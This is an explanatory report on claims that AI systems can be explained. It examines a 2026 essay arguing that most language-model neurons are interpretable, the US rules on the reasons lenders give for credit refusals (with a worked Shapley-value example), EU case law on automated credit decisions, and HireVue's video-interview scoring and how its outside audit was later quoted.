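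If Cammarata is right, copies of a model saved during training should show the neuron responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Superposition gives no reason to expect that sequence, and the neuron could just as easily have gone from "iy" to something unrelated, such as thunderstorms.

Readers have to be careful with examples like these, because people are good at finding a common theme after the fact. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. The neuron seems to make no sense until someone realises that all these things come from Italy. Ball uses this to illustrate Cammarata's point, but a determined person could probably find a link between almost any five objects.

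Cammarata also writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found a good explanation yet. This may be true, but it makes his theory hard to refute, since he can always blame a confusing neuron on bad tools or a lack of imagination. He still lists superposition as a possible cause, but he needs a way to decide, before looking at a neuron, what would count as evidence against his theory.

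One way to test the judges would be to take passages that activate many different neurons, shuffle them, and present each random set as if it came from a single neuron. If the judges found one main meaning in most of the real neurons but in few of these decoys, the result would be convincing. Cammarata's percentages would be much weaker evidence if the judges also found one in half of the decoys.

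### The numbers

| Model | What researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the much older GPT-2 XL and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used the explanation alone to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of a passage. An explanation scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations. Only 1.7 per cent of the neurons, or about 5,200, passed. Head Topics reports that this figure comes from the project's most generous measure.

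The new figure for GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reported, comes from Cammarata's work with current AI tools. He examined only 500 neurons, which may sound too few, but sampling error is not the problem. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n*, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points either way. By the same standard, the share in the whole model is therefore very likely between 66 and 74 per cent.

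The definition matters far more. If a stricter judge rejected half of the neurons that Cammarata accepted, the figure would fall to 35 per cent, and a larger sample would not settle who was right. The 2023 project also used a harder test, which required an explanation that predicted a neuron's activations. A neuron could fail because GPT-4 explained it badly, so the 1.7 per cent partly measured GPT-4's limits and probably understated how many neurons had a clear meaning. A neuron with one main meaning may also have several minor ones that make its activations hard to predict. So the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent does not measure scientific progress, even though both figures describe the same model.

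The most common comparison, from 1.7 to 90 per cent, is weaker still because the model and the unit also change. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is good work, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can have a positive or a negative activation, and the two may mean different things. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides *poles*. A neuron that detects legal language at one pole and cookery at the other counts as two poles with one job each, even though the neuron has two unrelated jobs. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole.

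Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles are not understood, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata writes that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He has promised the details in a technical companion paper, which is not known to have appeared. Until it does, outsiders cannot check how he chose the poles, who judged them or where he set the thresholds.

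### What other research suggests

Some recent work gives some support to Cammarata's claim. For *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers trained ordinary networks on data that fell into several clusters, without labelling which cluster each example belonged to. A substantial fraction of the neurons specialised in a single cluster, and many of those were mostly active for that cluster and no other. Ordinary training can therefore produce neurons with one clear role. But the researchers chose data with a simple structure, whereas human language does not fall into neat clusters.

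A small experiment on image models suggests otherwise. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random sparse-autoencoder features. For each one, an AI model looked at a grid of four pictures, named the concept they shared, and rated how clearly it could see that concept, from 1 to 4. The neurons scored 2.24, and the features scored substantially higher. Cammarata could reply that an automated judge shown four pictures might well have missed the V shape too. His critics could respond that a description that takes thousands of hours to find is not much use for checking a model.

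Neurons are only one part of a language model, and attention heads also do much of the computation. Before the essay appeared, Goodfire's own technology chief, Dan Balsam, said in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that the layers containing neurons were already fairly tractable. He expected that researchers would need other tools for attention and that no single tool would become dominant.

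### From labels to explanations

Suppose that researchers explain one of a model's answers by describing what ten neurons did, and that each label has a 90 per cent chance of being right. (The audit of Qwen3-32B does not show this, since a pole can have one main job and still get the wrong label.) If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten labels are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent. For the whole account to have a 90 per cent chance of being right, each label would need to be right about 99 per cent of the time. An account that involved a hundred neurons would almost certainly contain a mistake.

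Cammarata answers that errors are not independent. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every word filled in limits what the others can be. If a researcher has labelled a neuron "cookery" but it mainly feeds neurons related to contract law, the label is probably wrong and can be corrected. He argues that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety.

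It is a good reply, and it could raise the accuracy of each label well above 90 per cent. But crossword solvers sometimes fill a corner with words that fit each other and are all wrong, and they find out only when the answers are published. There are no published answers for a language model, so researchers would have to test their labels by changing neurons and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

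The essay's percentages count neurons whose function a person can describe. That meets only half of level 3, which requires researchers to have named parts of a model and tested them. Level 4 requires confidence that nothing important is missing, which the percentages don't measure.

### The critics and the enthusiasts

Neel Nanda mainly objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows how they could disagree about the same evidence. Cammarata can explain how "do it yourself" came to share a neuron with "iy", and he thinks they belong together. But anyone interpreting the neuron's activity in a particular sentence still has to work out which of the two it has detected.

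In the essay, Cammarata partly accepts this. He suggests counting a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit, arguing that the network groups those meanings because it treats them as similar. He calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He now thinks of a neuron as something like a gate, and would rather ask what it lets through and what it keeps out. This may be a better way to study neurons, but it makes the headline figure of 90 per cent less important, because that figure is about monosemanticity.

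Nanda's other objection is about completeness, which he illustrated with the neurons for pointed objects and socks. The audits cannot resolve it, because Cammarata identifies a neuron's main job and leaves out small offshoots, one of which could be a dangerous function. According to Head Topics, Nanda also said that a full understanding must explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

Others were harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's figure is about how whole models work, while Cammarata's 90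 per cent is about what single neurons respond to, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still not understand how the whole model works.

Potts's description is a little unfair, because the redesign of InceptionV1 is an experiment with a measurable result. It better fits the step from that result to the claim that interpretability as a whole might soon be manageable, which Cammarata himself calls "highly speculative".

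IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with a pointed parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had become only slightly less pessimistic about the chance that AI destroys humanity.

The strongest praise came from people who don't work on interpretability. Ball wrote that 15 October might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Evžen Wybitul, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that half of the posts he was seeing came from OpenAI staff outside the field who treated the essay as a second coming, and the other half from interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who thought it was fine. This is one person's impression of social media, but it is consistent with Nanda's reaction.

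Ball was more careful when he wrote at length a few days later, warning that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Ball had recently joined OpenAI to build a team working on policy for advanced AI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Neither Ball nor Roon was a disinterested outsider, though there is no evidence that the talks influenced what they wrote.

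Goodfire has the most obvious interest. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* presents understanding neural networks as a basis for engineering advanced AI systems, which is the business the company hopes to build. An essay that makes networks look easier to understand is good for that business and for the company's valuation. But Cammarata's history counts somewhat in his favour, because he is rejecting a theory he helped to spread and has publicly said he misread his best-known example.

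### Hedges, headlines and regulation

Cammarata labels his essay a working hypothesis, calls his audits preliminary and marks his last step as speculative. But he also titled it "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", and near the top he writes, without a hedge, that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". That claim overstated what he had shown by 15 October, because the evidence for the largest models is in the paper he has yet to publish. The careful statements elsewhere don't fully make up for this, since many more people will read the first paragraph of a 26,000-word essay than the last.

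Some journalists kept the caveats. In Brazil, Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) said in its opening paragraph that the hypothesis does not show that anyone can fully understand or control AI systems. In South Africa, van Rooyen's *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (2026) followed its cautious headline directly with local experts' warning that the findings were unverified. One of those experts, Steven Boykey Sidley of Rhodes University, pointed out that the work had not been peer reviewed.

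Other outlets left hedges out of their headlines, as had happened with Anthropic's findings. The Spanish site Xataka published *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo funciona*, and added in the rest of the headline that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem. Xataka explains in the article that Cammarata offers no definitive proof. In Romania, Știrile ProTV published *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA*, linked the theory in the headline to fears that AI could destroy humanity, and quoted a "researcher" as saying that its importance was hard to overestimate. The "researcher" was Andrew Curran, an AI commentator who had no part in the research and who said only that it *could* be that important.

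IBTimes UK said that debates over whether anyone can understand AI affect public trust, oversight and regulation, and that if models are more legible than people have claimed, "those arguments weaken". Andreessen Horowitz told governments something similar in 2023, but IBTimes UK made its claim conditional and did not oppose any particular law. No company, lobbyist or legislator is known to have cited the essay in a dispute over regulation.

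Anyone who did would face the same difficulty as the firm. The case for testing models is that nobody can rule out dangerous failures, and a list of what most neurons respond to would not change that. If Cammarata's method turned out to work well, it could support stricter rules. Amodei's reason for not wanting compulsory interpretability tests in 2025 was that the methods were immature. A regulator could require developers to use a reliable method before releasing a model.

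## Explainability claims in consumer credit

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant, close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. Lenders give these reasons in an *adverse action notice*. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and wanted applicants to be able to improve their finances or correct a mistake.

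The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises what a notice must contain. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. If a model lowers applicants' scores for owning an old car, the lender can give "age of automobile" as a reason without explaining how a car's age relates to repayment.

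Explaining a credit refusal is much easier than explaining a language model. People chose and labelled the inputs to a credit model, and the lender only has to identify the ones that did most to cause the refusal. A post-hoc explanation is enough, provided it is true, so the lender does not need level 4 understanding.

With a traditional scorecard, the lender can find the reasons with simple arithmetic. It awards points for income, debt and other inputs, adds them up, and looks for the inputs on which the applicant lost the most points. Machine-learning models make this harder because their inputs interact. A model may treat a large debt as serious only when income is low, so debt has no fixed point value. These models may also have many more inputs than a notice can list. The online lender Upstart told investors in 2020 that its models used more than 1,600 variables, whereas a notice usually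 gives about four reasons.

### What the vendors claim

Several companies say that they have overcome this difficulty. Zest AI, which sells lending models to banks and credit unions, promotes them as explainable. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019), Zest's founder Douglas Merrill and four colleagues claimed to prove that their way of dividing a score among the inputs was the only correct one, given a short list of assumptions. SHAP, the best-known rival method, has a similar proof based on different assumptions, and the two methods can give different answers for the same applicant. Neither proof shows that a refused applicant should care about its assumptions rather than the other's.

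The credit bureau Equifax took another approach with NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring that it launched in 2018. The company advertised that the network could give consumers logical and actionable reasons. It restricted the network during training so that each input can push the score in only one direction. Equifax can therefore guarantee that paying off a debt will never lower somebody's score if everything else stays the same. That is level 4 understanding of one specified failure, which is more than anyone can offer for a large language model. The guarantee doesn't show which of several inputs was the main reason for a refusal.

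FICO, whose credit scores most large American lenders use, was less confident that year. It ran a public contest for explainable credit models and told entrants that machine-learning algorithms were black boxes that lenders could not legally use unless someone found a way to explain them.

A vendor who calls a model "fully explainable" could mean that a lender can give the reasons the law requires, or that somebody can explain everything the model does. The second claim is far stronger, and a ranking of the model's inputs does not support it. Even the first claim depends on the quality of the method that produces the ranking.

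### How Shapley values rank the reasons

In 2017, the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a method that adapts a formula the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. In credit, SHAP divides the score among the inputs in the same way.

Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs and *S* any group of them. Write *v*(*S*) for the average score the model gives when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's own values and the rest have values from a comparison group, called the *baseline*. The contribution of input *i* is

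φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group. The second bracket is how much the score changes when the applicant's value of *i* becomes known. The first is a weight. Together they amount to revealing the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that *i* makes.

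Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and scores an applicant 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The lender refuses her. The table shows the average score at each stage, first with all applicants as the baseline and then with only approved applicants.

| What the model knows about her | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.60 | 0.80 |
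| Income only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With two inputs there are only two orders. Against all applicants, revealing her income first lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.50, and revealing it second lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.20. The same calculation for debt gives the other contribution:

income: ½ [(0.50 − 0.60) + (0.20 − 0.45)] = −0.175
debt: ½ [(0.45 − 0.60) + (0.20 − 0.50)] = −0.225

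The two contributions add up to −0.40, exactly the gap between her score and the average. Debt contributed more, so it is the first reason on the notice.

Against approved applicants, the sums are

income: ½ [(0.50 − 0.80) + (0.20 − 0.60)] = −0.35
debt: ½ [(0.60 − 0.80) + (0.20 − 0.50)] = −0.25

Income is now the first reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct. One explains why she scored below the typical applicant, and the other why she scored below the typical person who got a loan.

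The law doesn't require either baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B allows various methods of selecting reasons and gives two examples. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The examples were written for scorecards, but the choice is similar to the one in the table, except that the second group leaves out people who passed easily. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply. The difference hardly matters with two inputs, since both would appear on the notice, but with several hundred, changing the baseline could push a factor off the list.

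Another choice is how to fill in the inputs not yet revealed to the model. The simplest method takes them from anyone in the baseline, which can create people who could not exist, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The model's training data contained no such people, so its scores for them may be meaningless. The alternative method takes the missing values only from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already revealed. This avoids impossible people, but it can give a contribution to an input that the model ignores. If a model uses income and not postcode, a postcode in a poor area still suggests a low income, so revealing it lowers the expected score. A lender that listed postcode as a reason would be naming a factor its model had not scored, which Regulation B forbids.

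Computing power is also a limit, because twenty inputs form 1,048,576 possible groups and each extra input doubles the number. Programs therefore sample some of the groups or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

Finally, changing a factor that contributed to a refusal may not be enough to get an applicant approved. If the lender in the example approves anyone who scores at least 0.55, replacing the applicant's debt with that of a typical applicant would bring her score to only about 0.50, and she would still need a higher income. The notice would be accurate, but she could act on it and be refused again.

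### Testing the explanations

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the non-profit research group FinRegLab and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, was the most thorough test of commercial tools. It covered tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, as well as free methods such as SHAP. The researchers used credit bureau records to build models of credit card default, ranging from ordinary statistical formulas to neural networks. They then used each tool to explain the models' refusals.

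Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so the researchers had to test the explanations indirectly. They changed the inputs that a tool had identified and checked whether the applicant's score moved more than when they changed other inputs. If a tool identifies debt as decisive but the score barely moves when debt changes, the explanation is wrong. They also compared the reasons that different tools gave for the same refusal, and considered whether applicants could use the reasons to get approved later.

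Some, but not all, of the tools reliably found inputs that mattered to the model's decision, in both simple and complex models. No tool was best at everything. Even tools that performed well could identify different inputs for the same person, partly because credit records contain many overlapping measures, such as the balance on a card and the share of its limit in use. The researchers were more doubtful that the reasons gave applicants a dependable way to get approved.

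This result is fairly favorable to the vendors, because it shows that a lender with the right tool can often find factors that really influenced a refusal. It doesn't support a general claim that machine-learning models are explainable, because the result depended on which tool the lender used and how. A lender would have to run similar tests on its own model.

Krishna, Han and colleagues examined the differences between methods more closely in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said that they had come across explanation methods disagreeing in their daily work. The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP, on four datasets. One of these was a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants. They measured disagreement in several ways:

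- whether two methods put the same inputs among the most important few
- whether they put them in the same order
- whether they agreed that an input raised or lowered the score

The methods often disagreed, and more so on complex models. When shown conflicting explanations and asked what they would do, many data scientists relied on rules of thumb or chose the method they liked best.

Explanations can disagree even when no method is faulty, as the example with two baselines shows. But Regulation B requires *the* principal reasons, which implies that each refusal has a single correct list. Where several lists are defensible, a lender can choose the least embarrassing one or the one least likely to prompt a complaint. People can also deliberately manipulate such explanations to hide what a model relies on.

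### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. Her best-known paper, published in 2019, is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. By an interpretable model, she means one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard.

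She first argues that if a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, the lender could replace the black box with the explanation. If it doesn't match in every case, it is sometimes wrong, and the lender usually can't tell when. If an explanation method gave the true main reason 95 per cent of the time, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would send 5,000 of them a false reason.

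The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that imitate the whole model. Shapley values are instead calculated by running the model itself, and in a small example like the one above they are exact. But a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs has to estimate them, and even exact values only summarise the model's behaviour relative to one baseline.

Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for most problems in which the inputs already mean something, as they do in credit. If simple models were less accurate, lenders would approve more people who can't repay and refuse more who could. Her best evidence comes from FICO's contest. The company supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity loans, with 23 inputs for each, and expected entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as those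 about late payments, calculated a small score for each group, and combined these into an overall risk. Anyone could see how the parts fitted together, and the model was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried. FICO gave it a special award.

A lender could object that FICO's experts had already reduced raw credit records to 23 useful inputs. A complex model may have a larger advantage over an interpretable one when it has hundreds of unrefined inputs. Small gains are also valuable in lending. If a lender makes 200,000 loans a year and a better model reduces defaults from 5.0 to 4.8 per cent, 400 fewer borrowers default. Rudin accepts that good interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, but she argues that the lender should have to try, and should use a black box only if it can show that no interpretable model does as well. This is reasonable because the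 lender, unlike the applicant, has the data to make the comparison.

Even a simple model such as a scorecard needs a baseline, which is why the commentary on Regulation B offers two methods of choosing reasons from a scorecard. Rudin's proposal avoids the errors that come from approximating a model, but the lender must still decide whom to compare the applicant with.

### Whether the American guidance still stands

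In May 2022, CFPB director Rohit Chopra said in a press release that companies keep their legal responsibilities "when they let a black-box model make lending decisions". In the accompanying circular, the bureau said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then can't give specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a note, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

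The circular therefore cast doubt on the claims of companies such as Zest AI but didn't reject them. It allowed lenders to use post-hoc methods and made them responsible for proving that the methods worked. If a vendor's claim turned out to be false, the lender would be liable.

A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023), addressed vague reasons. The bureau publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and lenders had been tempted to tick whichever was closest. Under the circular, that is not enough. If an algorithm refuses somebody because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender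 may have to name the type of shop or its location. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had accused the card company CompuCredit of doing this, reducing limits for customers who used pawn shops and night clubs, among other places.

The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance. It did not single out either circular or dispute their statements about black boxes. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but is not known to have reissued either document.

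The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were never binding. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for borrowers, responded that "the law is still the law" and that lenders who ignored it could still face private lawsuits. State and other federal authorities can also enforce it. Most of what was in the circulars follows from the regulation's text, including the rule against simply ticking the closest reason on a list.

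In April 2026 the bureau changed Regulation B itself. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes, which concern indirect discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None changes the duty to give reasons. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the same three as the rule's core changes. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the government's auditors, gives their effective date as 21 July 2026.

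| Rule or guidance | What it means for a lender with an opaque model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | It must give refused applicants specific reasons | In force |
| Regulation B on notices | The reasons must be the factors the model actually scored | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 | Not understanding the model is no excuse, and the lender must check post-hoc explanations | Withdrawn |
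| Circular 2023-03 | It may not hide behind the checklist or vague wording | Withdrawn |
| Regulation B's "effects test" | It could be liable for a neutral factor that harmed one group more than others | Removed |

The regulation has no equivalent of the 2022 note about checking post-hoc explanations, so lenders no longer have a clear federal warning against relying on an untested tool. The bureau also said it would give low priority to enforcing the withdrawn guidance while its review continued.

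The end of the effects test also reduces what an applicant can do with a good explanation. Suppose a notice shows that a lender marked somebody down for shopping in certain places, and that this factor mostly affects one ethnic group. Before July 2026, Regulation B supported a complaint based on the effect alone. Under the bureau's new reading of the Act, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, and an accurate list of factors does not show what the lender intended.

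Other regulators have become more active. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. It also reports that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The applicant's rights can also depend on where a record came from. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law that also covers employers and insurers, a lender must identify any outside company whose report contributed to a refusal.

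Colorado has gone further, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). From January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing all the data would help applicants whose records contain mistakes, but it wouldn't explain the decision, because an applicant who receives 1,600 correct entries still doesn't know which ones led to the refusal.

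### The European Court's ruling

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to a significant decision that a computer made alone can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a credit agency must disclose about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The Austrian authorities agreed that it owed her more information than it had given, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing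 the decision, declined to act. A Viennese court then referred the question of disclosure to the Court of Justice.

The judges ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would satisfy this. The judges thus recognised that level 1 understanding, reading the numbers, is no use to the person affected. They suggested it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

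Under that suggestion, a European lender in the worked example might have to say that the score would have been about 0.50 with a typical applicant's debt. An American lender could write only "level of debt". The European lender can easily calculate the new score by running the model again, without averaging over orders as a Shapley value requires. But it still has to decide which changes to report, and an applicant could reasonably take the statement as a promise that reducing her debt would be enough.

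Dun & Bradstreet had also objected that its methods were trade secrets. The judges ruled that a company making this objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. This matters because a vendor's claims of explainability are hard to test while its method stays secret.

The European duty is narrower in one way. An American lender must offer its reasons to everyone it refuses, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The European right to information about a system's logic applies only to automated decisions, and people have to ask for it. Neither duty requires anyone to explain what happens inside the model.

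### Banks and mechanistic interpretability

Banks have so far made little use of research that does examine a model's internals. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry* (2024), by Ashkan Golgoon, Khashayar Filom and Arjun Ravi Kannan of the card company Discover, is an early example. They gave GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, prompts about possible violations of fair lending law. They traced its answers to a few attention heads by copying activations between prompts, as Sandoval did with Llama.

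This is level 3 evidence about a small, old model doing a compliance task, which is very different from deciding who gets a loan. For an ordinary credit model with labelled inputs, the method would add little to what Shapley values or a simpler model can offer. It could become more useful if lenders let language models read bank statements or applicants' letters, because a ranking of the words that mattered most would not adequately explain a decision.

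Regulators don't regard the problem as solved for such systems. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI developers struggle to make their models "explainable, and replicable", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. No bank is known to have used mechanistic interpretability to write the reasons on an adverse action notice.

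## Explainability claims in hiring and insurance

American lenders must explain why they refuse someone credit, but employers generally don't have to explain why they reject a job applicant. A candidate scored by software therefore learns little beyond what the employer and the vendor choose to disclose. HireVue, a vendor in Utah, has disclosed more than most, and critics have examined its statements closely. Its customers send candidates questions, the candidates record their answers on a webcam, and software can score the recordings.

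### Scoring faces

Harwell (2019), in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, reported that more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, used HireVue's AI assessments, and that the system had analysed over a million job seekers. Half an hour of video could yield up to 500,000 data points. According to Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief psychologist, facial movements could make up 29 per cent of a candidate's score, and the rest came from words and voice. To adapt the test to a job, HireVue had the employer's current staff take it and compared their responses with their sales figures or other results. Candidates scored well if they resembled the staff with good results.

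HireVue did not claim it could explain the scores. Loren Larsen, its chief technology officer, said the AI did not explain its decisions or give candidates their scores, which he called "not relevant". Harwell added that the company did not always know how the system picked out a future top performer.

HireVue's claims were about quality. Mondragon's claim that AI could process an interview "without bias" was overstated. A model that learns from a firm's most successful staff can learn whatever helped them succeed, including favouritism. The company had also declined to open the system to an independent audit, so outsiders could not check the claim.

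Larsen replied to critics that human recruiters are the "ultimate black box", and he had a point. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler, a critic of HireVue, cites an experiment in which recruiters treated otherwise identical résumés differently depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Software is easier to test for bias, because someone can run an answer through it, change one sentence and run it again, whereas a recruiter would remember the first version. But only people with access to the software can run that test. A biased model may also affect applicants at a hundred employers, while a biased recruiter affects applicants at only one.

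### The complaint of 2019

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. EPIC accused the company of deceiving candidates by denying that it used facial recognition. The FTC's definition of that term includes software that reads expressions or emotions from a face, as HireVue's did.

EPIC's web page *In re HireVue* quotes the company as saying that it "does not use facial recognition technology". EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) gives a longer version, in which HireVue also denied tracking facial features "for identity recognition purposes". This can be read as a denial that HireVue used faces to identify people, and EPIC did not show that the company did so. The charge of deception therefore depended on whether candidates would understand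 "facial recognition technology" as the FTC did.

EPIC's other charge was that the assessments were unfair because candidates could not understand or challenge a score when the algorithms were secret, "even to HireVue itself, in some cases". This fits what Harwell had reported. The FTC is not known to have acted on the complaint.

In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020. It said software had become so much better at analysing language that analysing faces no longer added much. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that non-verbal data supplied about 0.25 per cent of the predictive power in most cases, and 4 per cent for jobs dealing with customers.

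Those figures are compatible with Mondragon's 29 per cent, because a component can make up much of a score and still add almost no information. It may repeat what the words already show or be mostly noise. HireVue removed the visual component from older models only as each came up for its annual review, so some candidates' faces may have counted for a while after the decision. TechTarget later reported that the company was also dropping its analysis of vocal tone, again because it no longer helped with prediction.

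EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint, while HireVue credited its own research. The complaint and the research may both have played a part.

### How an audit grew

HireVue used the same announcement to publicise an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers one use of HireVue's products, the ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. ORCAA found that these worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), repeated the finding in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog. HireVue was still quoting it in a 2026 guide for corporate customers, though the wording had changed since the audit.

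| Document | The finding as quoted | What it tells readers about the scope |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAA's report | "The assessments work as advertised" | "not a comprehensive audit", and the case is "not necessarily common or representative" |
| HireVue's press release | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" | An early-career assessment, "as a representative use case" |
| Zuloaga's blog post | "The HireVue assessments work as advertised" | "a representative pre-built assessment" |
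| HireVue's 2026 guide | "Hirevue assessments work as advertised" | Nothing about the limits |

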